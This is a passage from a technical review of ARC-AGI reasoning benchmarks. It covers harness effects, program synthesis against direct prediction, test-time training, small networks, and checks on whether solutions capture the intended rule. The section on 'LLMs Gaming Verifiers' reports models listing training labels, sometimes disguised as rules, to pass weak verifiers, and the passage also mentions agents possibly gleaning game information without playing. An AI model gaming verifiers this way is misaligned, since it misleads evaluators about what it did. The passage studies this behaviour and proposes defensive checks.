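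High scores on public games need some caution, because a coding agent with broad access to its computer might pick up information about a game without playing it. Rodionov found ways this could happen in earlier versions of the system and blocked the known ones. The prompts and code contain nothing specific to any game, but the games have been public since the spring.

Scores on hidden games are lower. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder's system reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single GPU. Its agents try a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. They keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, which they can still use when the conversation grows too long for the model to read at once. A year earlier, Tufa Labs had won a trial competition with 12.58%, according to ARC Prize's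 *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, though that contest used only three hidden games.

### What the model can remember

Commercial models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that feeds the game to the model and keeps its notes. ARC Prize uses two harnesses. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, keeps the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

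*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives results for one model with both harnesses on the semi-private games. Higher effort lets the model reason for longer.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
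| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The model scored almost full marks at every level shown when it used the adapter. Without it, the score depended strongly on effort and the runs cost more. Extra reasoning lowered the cost because the model finished games in fewer actions and so made fewer requests.

GPT-6 Astra also did some of what Rodionov's system was designed to make a model do. ARC Prize observed it describing game mechanics as compact logical rules and inventing a shorthand language to track the game and plan its moves. The model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

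OpenAI had already drawn attention to the problem in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The two settings retain reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. OpenAI had an interest in a harness that suited its models, but ARC Prize later found a gap of a similar kind in its own tests of GPT-6 Astra.

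Newer models show the same pattern. Faisal gives these scores from December 2026:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness is better for ranking models because it treats every company's model alike. But it also tests how well a model summarises its own thinking, since anything the model leaves out of its notes is lost. The adapter scores are better evidence of whether a model can find the rules of an unfamiliar game. By that measure, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon can find them almost every time.

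An agent can keep its memory outside the model. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the competition's paper track with an agent that keeps a complete record of its observations and actions and searches this record with code. Such an agent can test a new hypothesis about the rules against every earlier move without relying on its notes. A version from March 2026 scored 50.2% on the public games.

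## Is it better to write a program or to predict the answer directly?

ARC scores only the output grid, so a solver can predict it directly without writing a program. NVARC won the 2025 competition this way. The agents in Frieder's 2026 system write and test programs instead, and this approach fails in different ways from direct prediction.

A solver can test a program on the demonstrations before using up a guess, but it can't test a directly predicted grid this way. However, the search may find no program that fits the demonstrations, while direct prediction always produces an answer.

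Some rules are also hard to put into code. Suppose a puzzle turns upright shapes blue and flat ones red, and a program decides by comparing height with width. One of the shapes is this:

```
0 3 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 3 3
```

The program turns the shape red because it is four cells tall and five wide, but many people would call it an upright block with a tail. A programmer could add a rule about tails, but the next odd shape might need another rule. A neural network can learn this kind of judgement from examples without a definition. Programs are better at counting. A program counts 17 shapes as reliably as three, while a network that fills in cells can easily be off by one.

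### One network trained both ways

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, compared the two approaches while keeping almost everything else the same. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write a Python program from the demonstrations, and another to write the output grid directly. Both copies were trained on the same generated puzzles.

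Those puzzles grew out of 100 "seeds", which are hand-written solutions to ARC training puzzles. Each seed has a description in words, a function that transforms a grid and a function that draws random input grids. A language model turned them into new puzzles:

1. The model reads some of the descriptions and writes a new one that changes or combines them.
2. The system finds the seeds with the most similar descriptions, and the model uses them as examples while it writes code for the new puzzle.
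3. The computer runs the new input function and passes the grids through the new transformation.

The code that generates input grids is important because a language model can't reliably write out complicated grids directly, and a rule about enclosed areas, for example, needs grids that contain them.

For each test puzzle, the program writer produced hundreds or thousands of programs, and the system kept those that fitted the demonstrations. The combined system used the direct prediction only when no program fitted. The table gives the percentage of the 400 public test puzzles solved with two guesses. In some rows, the direct predictor also had test-time training, which is further training on each test puzzle's demonstrations.

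| Generated training puzzles | Programs per puzzle | Programs only | Direct only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000, described by GPT-4o-mini | 2,048 | 11.07 | 13.50 | 19.50 |
| 100,000, described by GPT-4 | 2,048 | 18.78 | 15.25 | 26.50 |
| 200,000, from 160 seeds | 10,000 | 30.50 | 19.25 | 37.50 |
| The same, with test-time training | 10,000 | 30.50 | 29.75 | 43.25 |
| 400,000, with test-time training and reranking | 20,000 | 38.00 | 43.00 | 56.75 |

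In the first row, the separate scores add up to 24.57% and the combined system solved 19.50%, so the puzzles that both models solved can make up only about 5% of the total. Each model failed on most of the puzzles that the other solved. Any two networks will differ somewhat by chance, so Li and colleagues trained many copies from different random starting points. Models tended to solve the same puzzles as others of their type, whether they wrote programs or predicted answers directly.

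The program writer did better on exact computation and on puzzles that combine several ideas. Li and colleagues also used ConceptARC, where each puzzle tests a single concept. On these puzzles, writing programs worked better for counting, and direct prediction worked better for judging whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. The second result is a little surprising, because the direct predictor learned such judgements from puzzles that were all generated by Python programs. In theory, the two networks should agree given unlimited training data, since either could learn to imitate any rule.

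Writing more seeds soon stopped helping. Li and colleagues suggest that each seed adds a few basic concepts and that 100 seeds already cover most of them. Generating more puzzles from the same seeds kept helping. Better descriptions helped mainly the model that writes programs, which gained almost 8 points when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions. The model that predicts answers directly gained less than 2.

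Sampling more programs raised the score almost steadily. About 9% of the programs that fitted the demonstrations gave a wrong output for the held-out grid. Roughly half of those errors were on puzzles where most of the programs that fitted the demonstrations were right, so a majority vote among those programs would have removed them.

The program writer depends heavily on this large number of samples. To run the system on the competition's computer, Li and colleagues had to limit it to a few hundred programs per puzzle and drop test-time training. On the hidden puzzles, the programs solved 4%, direct prediction 18%, and the two together 19%, so writing programs added little when the model was small and time was short.

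With more computing, adding programs to the best direct predictor clearly helped, raising the score by almost 14 points (last row of the table). Li and colleagues also point to later work by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, who reached 61.9% with Li and colleagues' program-writing model and direct predictor, and 47.1% without either. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that test-time training can't fully replace program writing. This is weaker evidence than the result in the table, because the 47.1% system lacked the direct predictor as well as the program-writing model.

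### Training on the demonstrations

Test-time training lets a direct predictor learn from a puzzle's demonstrations before answering it, without using any hidden answers. With three demonstrations, the system can show the model two, train it to produce the output of the third, and then repeat with a different one left out.

Three examples are very little to train on, so systems also train on altered copies of each puzzle. Rotating every grid in a puzzle by 90 degrees, or swapping red and blue throughout, produces another valid puzzle with a closely related rule.

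Nguyen and Trinh describe how the released version of NVARC does this with a model of 4 billion parameters:

1. Add a small set of new weights to the model and train them on 128 altered copies of the demonstrations. These combine the eight ways to turn or flip a grid with 16 ways to shuffle the colours.
2. Show the model the held-out input in 16 altered views.
3. In each view, build the output cell by cell and keep every version whose total probability stays above 0.2.
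4. Undo the alterations and have the model rate each distinct output in eight new views.
5. Submit the two outputs with the highest scores.

Step 3 can leave at most four complete grids per view, because five probabilities above 0.2 would add up to more than 1. A grid's score in step 5 is the number of times the search found it, minus the average of -ln(p) over the new views, where p is the probability the model gives the grid. A grid found 12 times with an average of 0.5 scores 11.5, well above the 2.9 for a grid found three times with an average of 0.1.

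Comparing views should catch mistakes caused by the text's layout, but a model that infers the wrong rule from one view may do so from every view.

The whole procedure takes between 517 and 1,371 seconds per puzzle on one of the competition's GPUs. The competition allows twelve hours on four GPUs, an average of 720 seconds of GPU time for each of the 240 puzzles, so there is little time to spare. Chollet and colleagues put the cost of the winning 2025 entry at $0.20 per puzzle.

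Test-time training seems to improve direct prediction a lot. In Li and colleagues' largest experiment, it raised the score from 29.1% to 39.3%, and reranking the answers in several views raised it further to 43.0%. N8python's *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* reports an even larger gain for a network with 50 million parameters, from 9.0% to 47.75% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. But the lower score is for one plain answer per puzzle, while the higher one also uses 128 altered views and two guesses, so training explains only part of the difference.

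Chollet and colleagues regard the retrained weights as a program for the puzzle. This is partly right, since the network will accept any new grid, as a Python function would. But checking the network against the three demonstrations is much less informative than checking a program, because the network has just trained on them and may reproduce them from memory, while a five-line function is too short to store them. The system could keep one demonstration out of training and test the network on it, but would then have only two left to learn from.

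### Very small networks

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, has about 7 million parameters and learned only from puzzles. It starts with a rough answer and improves it repeatedly. In outline:

```
x = the input grid
y = a first guess at the output
z = working notes, as a list of numbers
repeat up to 16 times:
    repeat n times:
        update z, using x, y and z
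    update y, using y and z
```

One small network does all the updates. Because it runs many times, it can do a long computation with few parameters.

While training on the demonstrations, the network learns a separate list of numbers for each puzzle, called a task embedding. When it answers, it doesn't read the demonstrations again, and the embedding determines which rule it applies. The network must be trained again to solve a new puzzle.

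Vakde argues that "7 million" is misleading because the embeddings contain more than 100 million further weights and make the model more like a lookup table. This seems a fair point about size, but it doesn't mean the model has stored the answers, since the test outputs were not in its training data.

Training takes 48 hours on four Nvidia H100 GPUs. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) calculates that the competition's computer provides about 1/32 of that computing power in its twelve hours. McGovern therefore trained a model on public puzzles in advance and only fine-tuned it during the run. The fine-tuned model scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2.

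Vakde's own network is an ordinary transformer without the repeated updates. It uses the three-dimensional position code described earlier and a task embedding for each puzzle. Removing either one lowered its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 44% to 24%. In *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, Vakde had reported 27.5% for an earlier version that cost $2 to train, and put the Tiny Recursive Model's cost at 333 times as much, about $670.

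CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, relies least on training data. It trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle, and looks for the shortest description of the grids. The weights count towards the length, so memorising the demonstrations in them doesn't make the description shorter. This is minimum description length again, but the method gradually adjusts a network instead of searching through programs. The table compares the three.

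| Network | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one RTX 4070 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | 8% | 48 hours on four H100s for all puzzles |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | 7% | 1.5 hours on one RTX 5090 for all puzzles, or 67 cents |

The transformer also scored 20% when Vakde trained it on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does. More than half of its 44% score therefore came from learning on many puzzles at once.

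It's unclear how much the repeated updates contribute. Vakde's transformer almost matches the Tiny Recursive Model without them, but later networks in the Tiny Recursive Model's family have done better. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and cites 53.8% and 16.0% for URM, a larger network in that family. URM trained for twice as many rounds, so its lead may not come from its design. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compared the Tiny Recursive Model with VARC, Hu and colleagues' image-based network, under equal training budgets. The Tiny Recursive Model did much worse when it skipped general training and had only test-time training, while VARC stayed competitive.

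The cheapest network to run needs no training on the new puzzle. *BDH-CQ* (2026) presents a model with 150 million parameters, trained in advance on puzzles from re-ARC, ARC-GEN and other collections. It solved 29.5% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles at a cost of $0.0007 per puzzle, excluding training. That is about 1/57 of the cost of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model.

All three networks in the table lose at least four-fifths of their score when tested on ARC-AGI-2. Its puzzles usually combine two or more rules, and Li and colleagues found that direct prediction is weak at combining ideas. That weakness may explain the drop, but the drop isn't proof of it, because systems that write programs also struggled with ARC-AGI-2. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes spending three months with a colleague extending SOAR to the new puzzles. They scored 1.67% on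 the semi-private set, or two puzzles out of 120.

These networks also do poorly when they have few examples. Mondorf and colleagues trained VARC on their generated grid tasks, without test-time training, and it answered 17.6% of the test inputs correctly with three examples of each task and 77.4% with 24. So VARC could learn most of these rules, but it needed more than three examples. A person with a new puzzle can't supply more examples without a generator for that puzzle.

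### A search with no neural network

AlexNot finds programs without any neural network. Case and Danger (2026) built it to see how far purely symbolic methods could get, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It runs an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses the puzzle, which favors short programs that make few errors. Hand-written pattern matchers guide the search using basic ideas such as movement and counting. AlexNot outputs readable programs and a probability for each answer.

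AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 test puzzles (13.33%). It takes 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which costs $0.000035. NVARC costs $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much.

Case and Danger compare the 13.33% with the top three scores from 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. Those scores are from hidden puzzles, though, and people who write pattern matchers by hand can look at the public ones. Still, 13.33% is much better than what Trelis got from language models that write Python, and better than the scores of the small networks in the table above.

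Because AlexNot takes under five minutes to run on all 240 hidden puzzles, Case and Danger could run it alongside NVARC. The two systems together scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than alone.

The evidence for this is weaker than in Li and colleagues' experiments. Nguyen and Trinh ran the released NVARC model four times and got an average of 28.96%, so AlexNot added about 2.6 points, or three puzzles. Repeated runs of NVARC models vary by about 2 points, so luck could easily produce such a gain. If AlexNot had solved 13.33% of the hidden puzzles, independently of NVARC, the two together would have solved about 38%. Either the two systems mostly solve the same puzzles, or AlexNot does worse on hidden puzzles than on public ones, or the combined system often submits the wrong candidates.

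### Agents that do both

Li and colleagues' combined system tried programs first and switched to direct prediction only if every program failed. They thought a better system would go back and forth between the two, much as people move between intuition and deliberate reasoning.

A coding agent can do this within a single puzzle. For the upright and flat shapes, it could use code to find and print each shape, judge by looking which are upright, and then use code to fill in the colours. The refiner in Frieder's system likewise edits grids that programs have produced.

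Running code seems to help strong models. *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), from the company Symbolica, reported that its code-running agent raised GPT-5.2's score on the public puzzles by 10 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 20, compared with ordinary written reasoning. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent reached 85.28%. The models may have seen the public answers in training, but that would affect both sides of the comparison, so the gains are more informative than the final score. Some of the improvement may come from the agent's ability to try several ideas on one puzzle.

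Nguyen and Trinh's results on the competition's computer also favor programs. Their best direct predictor averaged 33.06% over five runs, while their two reasoning models that checked programs scored 44.03% and 56.67%. Those two models are much larger, with 27 and 125 billion parameters against the direct predictor's 4 billion, so the gap can't be attributed to programs alone.

Direct prediction has worked better for small models on a tight budget, as NVARC's 24% and Trelis's 1.67% suggest. Once a model can write a correct program in a few attempts, programs lose their main drawback and can still be checked against the demonstrations. I think this explains most of the shift towards code between 2025 and 2026.

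It is harder to tell whether Li and colleagues' division between exact and perceptual rules still holds. One could run the same agent on the same puzzles twice, once without code and once with a ban on changing any output by hand, and compare which puzzles it solved. No one seems to have published such a test for the systems of 2026. Agents now score around 90%, so they solve most puzzles of both kinds, but these scores don't show whether they solve the perceptual ones with programs.

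Editing the grid by hand also has drawbacks. If the agent's program wrongly turns the block with a tail red and the agent corrects only the grid, the program will make the same mistake on the next shape of that kind. The agent also can't test its correction on the demonstrations unless it writes it into the code.

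## Does a program that fits the examples show that the model found the rule?

A coding agent usually stops once its program reproduces the demonstrations, but a program can do that without containing the target rule. Here are two demonstrations of a rule that keeps the upper of two lines and erases the lower one:

```
5 5 0      5 5 0         0 8 8      0 8 8
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0         0 0 0  ->  0 0 0
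0 3 3      0 0 0         1 1 0      0 0 0
```

One program could simply store the two outputs. Another could keep the colour with the highest number, since 5 is more than 3 and 8 is more than 1. That is an accident of these grids, because the numbers are only labels for colours. A third program could keep the top row and erase everything else. This is a reasonable reading of the demonstrations, and a model that chooses it has made no mistake. The following input tells the programs apart:

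```
input      upper line   top row    highest number
0 0 0      0 0 0        0 0 0      0 0 0
2 2 0      2 2 0        0 0 0      0 0 0
0 7 7      0 0 0        0 0 0      0 7 7
```

The program that stored the outputs has no answer for this grid. Many other held-out cases would be less informative. If the new grid again had a line in the top row with the higher number, only that program would fail.

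### Labels instead of a rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models that stored the examples even though the task asked for a rule. Each task describes some trains and their cars, and gives the direction of each train. The model must write the shortest logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains. A very small task might have two trains:

```
train0 has car0, which is red.      train0 goes east.
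train1 has car1, which is blue.     train1 goes west.
```

These are two possible answers:

```
rule:    eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
labels:  eastbound(train0).
```

Under the rule, a train T is eastbound if it has a red car C. The second answer only repeats a label from the task. A verifier that checks the directions of the listed trains accepts both answers, because the task has no held-out trains.

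Helff and colleagues tell the two apart by renaming the objects and rerunning the same answer without querying the model again. Here train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, while red stays red. The rule still picks out the right train, but the label fails because no train is called train0 any more.

They ran this test on 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. In the table, a task counts as solved only if the answer still works after the renaming.

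| Model | Hardest level: solved | Hardest level: label lists | All levels: label lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 | 0 |

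(For GPT-5-mini at high effort, Helff and colleagues give a total of 84 in their text, but their counts by level add up to 83.)

Without the renaming, the weaker model, GPT-5-nano, would have scored about 77% on the hardest tasks, compared with about 50% for GPT-5.

All the models that listed labels had probably gone through reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers. Helff and colleagues had to presume this for the OpenAI models. None of the models without such training listed labels. Two models with it, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, didn't either, but OLMo-3.1, which had the same training as OLMo-3 32B for longer, produced 13 lists.

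Lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern. Ministral-3 14B solved about as many tasks as GPT-5-nano and never listed labels, although only half of its replies were valid logic programs.

Some lists were worded as rules. In one task, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has one particular car, or another particular car, and so on. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal the shortcut. A simpler explanation is that the model worded its list as a rule because the task asked for one.

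The best evidence about the cause is a training experiment. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the train tasks, changing only whether the verifier checked the original task or the renamed one. With the first verifier, the rewards on original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. Then the reward on the renamed tasks levelled off while the other kept rising, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the second verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

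So training with a weak verifier can lead a model to list labels. The experiment doesn't prove that GPT-5-nano learned the habit this way, since OpenAI has not published its training tasks. All of the evidence also comes from tasks about trains. When a number sequence or grid puzzle has held-out cases, listing the demonstrations earns no reward, so models may behave differently there.

### Unintended rules for grids

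Renaming the trains would not catch a rule that uses the wrong property, such as "has a short car" when the target rule is "has a red car". In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of mistake by asking three models to solve ConceptARC puzzles and state the rule in words. They then compared each stated rule with the one the puzzle's designers intended.

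In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects from the grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid for the test. In another puzzle, the output is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent numbers and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

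Beger and colleagues call such rules "correct-unintended". The next table shows results for models that read the grids as text and could run Python. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns break down the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
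| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73.0 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's, or 9% if unclear and missing rules are left out. On grids alone, o3 was slightly more accurate than people. When a correct grid counts only if it comes with the intended rule, o3 scored about 55% and people scored between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were the intended ones.

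The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because people saw coloured pictures and so could not have used the colour numbers. Classifying the rules also takes judgement, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. The models' rules varied between runs. Beger and colleagues ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and its rule fell into the same category all three times for only a little over half of the grids.

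Some unintended rules would also pass additional held-out cases. In one puzzle, the answer depends on the colour of the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead picked the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle around it). This rule also works on the puzzle's other test grids, because covered shapes have missing cells, but it would fail if the bottom shape were only slightly covered.

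Checking only the output grid can also miss cases where a model found the correct rule. When the models saw pictures instead of text, o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%.

### Small changes to the examples

If a model has found the rule, it should do nearly as well when the examples change in a way that doesn't affect the rule. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight examples of a list function and changed one or two numbers in the output of one example. GPT-4 did much worse, even when they warned it that some examples might be wrong. People also did worse, but their scores fell less.

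In the task with an invented language, the commands translate into English colour words. GPT-4's accuracy also fell when Qiu and colleagues replaced these colour words with made-up ones and kept the grammar the same.

They also noticed that when a rule failed on an example, GPT-4 often added an exception for that example instead of looking for a new rule. In one task, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from a list. Its next rule was to remove 6 if the list contained it, and otherwise to remove 2. A program revised this way can fit every demonstration and still be little better than a lookup table.

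Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, repeated the test with wrong examples on newer models from 2024. Each model saw ten examples and wrote a Python function. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the function was right for every held-out case. A Caesar cipher shifts every letter by the same number of places, and Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on.

| Model | Task | No wrong examples | One in ten wrong | Three in ten wrong |
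|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Caesar cipher | 68.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o | Atbash cipher | 48.0 | 34.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | List functions | 39.9 | 36.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caesar cipher | 50.0 | 24.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | List functions | 43.1 | 40.8 | 30.5 |

One wrong example had little effect on average accuracy on list functions, and GPT-4o improved on the Caesar cipher. But results on individual tasks can change even when the average doesn't. In one case accuracy stayed the same although the result changed on 30% of the tasks, so about as many tasks must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

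Not all of this instability comes from the wrong examples, because models' results also vary between identical runs. In *PotARCin*, which used newer models, GPT-5.4 passed a set of tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both.

The clearest evidence of how newer models handle changed examples comes from changing only the symbols. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC grids with characters such as !, ? and &, kept the puzzles otherwise identical, and gave them to GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2.

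They take this as a sign that the model has adapted too closely to the usual digits and may use their numerical properties as shortcuts. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for the model to split into cells. Either way, part of the model's score depended on a notation unrelated to the rules.

### Right in one place and wrong in another

When a model predicts answers directly, getting one held-out case right is weak evidence that it found the rule. Mondorf and colleagues gave models ten held-out inputs for each of their generated grid tasks. Qwen3.5-27B, the best model they tested this way, answered 63.5% of the inputs correctly. It got at least one right on 93% of the tasks, but all ten right on only 23%.

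If, on each task, the model either knew the rule perfectly or got every input wrong, it would have solved all ten inputs on 63.5% of the tasks. It would have done so on about 1% if its successes on different inputs were independent. The real figure was between these, so the model often had part of the rule, or had the rule and applied it unreliably.

A program removes the second problem, because a computer applies it the same way every time. *PotARCin* gives the model the demonstrations of an ARC puzzle and sets five tests:

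1. Write a program for the rule, which must work on around 300 further cases.
2. Decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule.
3. Make up a new pair that follows it.
4. Repair a pair that breaks it.
5. Find an input that would produce a given output.

The five models, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of the drop is inevitable because five tests give a model more chances to fail than one, but the variety of the tests also mattered. On 20 puzzles where GPT-5.4 had passed everything, running each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for running a single test five times.

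The programs did best under further testing. For those 20 puzzles, no program that had passed went on to fail when tested on up to 10,000 more cases. In the other tests, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten new versions for 15 of the 20 puzzles.

Models also gave answers that contradicted their own correct programs. When a model had written a correct program but answered one of the other tests wrongly, the program agreed with the wrong answer only 21% of the time. However, each test ran in a new conversation, so the model could not see its program and had to infer the rule again. A correct program therefore shows that the model can find the rule, but it may not find it every time.

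Only about 3% of the models' programs passed on re-ARC's broader versions of the puzzles. In one puzzle, every demonstration is a 3-by-3 grid with one grey cell in each row, and that cell's position determines the row's new colour. The re-ARC version extends this rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions.

### Programs that reproduce wrong answers

A wrong answer can contain information about the rule a solver used. In LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, the researchers searched for programs that produce the same wrong grids as people and models. Their method works like this:

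```
input:   a puzzle, a correct program for it, and one wrong answer
repeat 15 times:
    ask a language model to change a few lines of the program
        so that it gives the wrong answer
    remove any lines that no longer affect the output
    run the new program on the test grid
    keep it if the output matches the wrong answer
```

For larger grids, LeGris and colleagues allowed up to two cells to differ. The human answers came from an earlier study with more than 1,700 participants. After removing likely mouse slips, copied inputs and blank grids, they found a matching program for 49.1% of the remaining 7,402 wrong attempts. On the half of the puzzles that had hand-written programs, trying every possible single-line change to those programs, more than 16 million in all, matched only 25.8% of the wrong attempts.

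In one puzzle, the rule turns every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer matches a program that makes the rightmost shape red. That program fits the first two demonstrations but not the third.

The programs for wrong answers were usually simpler than the correct ones, and were 19.1% shorter on average on the puzzles with hand-written programs. Removing unused lines always shortens programs a little, so LeGris and colleagues also ran the method on correct answers, and those programs became only 5.2% shorter.

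For about 21% of the matched human errors, the matching program fit some of the demonstrations but not all. These programs fit the first demonstrations more often than the last ones, which suggests that some people settled on a rule early and didn't check it against the rest. Another possible explanation is that puzzle designers put the simpler examples first. For another 1.7% of the matched errors, the program fit every demonstration, so those people may have found a valid rule and still been marked wrong.

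For the remaining matched errors, about three-quarters of the total, the programs fit none of the demonstrations. People probably didn't infer all of these rules from the examples. Some may have known the correct rule and left out a step, or made a mistake while drawing the grid.

Each program only has to fit one wrong answer, so a match doesn't show that the program is the rule behind that answer. Half of the matched human grids fit two or more different programs. The edits also can't add lines, so the method will tend to miss rules more complicated than the correct one.

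### The effect of more reasoning

LeGris and colleagues applied the method to two open models, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort. The last column compares the programs the method produced for wrong answers with those it produced for correct ones.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers matched | Shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
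| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |

With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's mistakes became less simple. Better solvers also made mistakes that fit more of the demonstrations. About 20% of the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors at low effort fit some of the demonstrations, and 3.0% fit all of them. For Qwen3.5-27B, the shares were 40% and 6.7%. As models improve, a larger share of their errors may come from ambiguous puzzles.

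People and models still tended to fail on different puzzles. The rank correlation between their success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 among the models and effort levels.

With high rather than low reasoning effort, GPT-5-mini found genuine rules for about 250 more train tasks, but it also listed labels instead of giving a rule for 83 more. Most of the additional answers that passed the original verifier were therefore real rules, although Helff and colleagues emphasise the lists.

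On ConceptARC without Python, raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its share of correct grids from 68.3% to 77.1%, but less than half of that gain came from grids for which o3 also stated the intended rule. With Python, the gain was about as large, and all of it came from such grids. Since o3 often changed its stated rule between runs, this difference may not mean much.

More reasoning lets a model test more ideas, including shortcuts. Whether it ends up with the rule depends partly on what the verifier accepts.

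### Checks that an evaluator can use

Held-out cases work best when they separate rival rules. An evaluator can find such cases by looking for inputs on which programs that fit the demonstrations disagree, much as Chan and Cotterell's learner chooses its questions. If a rival rule is as natural as the target rule, the fair response is to add one of these inputs to the demonstrations. The held-out cases also need to avoid repeating accidental patterns in the demonstrations. In the two-line example, a generator that always gives the upper line the higher colour number could produce a million held-out cases without exposing the rule based on those numbers.

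Renaming takes less work, because it needs no new examples. For the two-line puzzle, an evaluator could swap colours 5 and 3 in the input and output of the first demonstration and rerun the program. A program that keeps the highest-numbered colour would then keep the wrong line. The evaluator must not change any name that is part of the rule, as Helff and colleagues did with the colours of the cars. For example, a program that turns shapes green should not have to work after green becomes red.

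Running the same program on renamed data tests the program. Giving the model the renamed puzzle from the start, as in the experiment with GPT-5.2, tests whether the model can find the rule again in a different notation. A model can fail the second test even if its original program passes the first.

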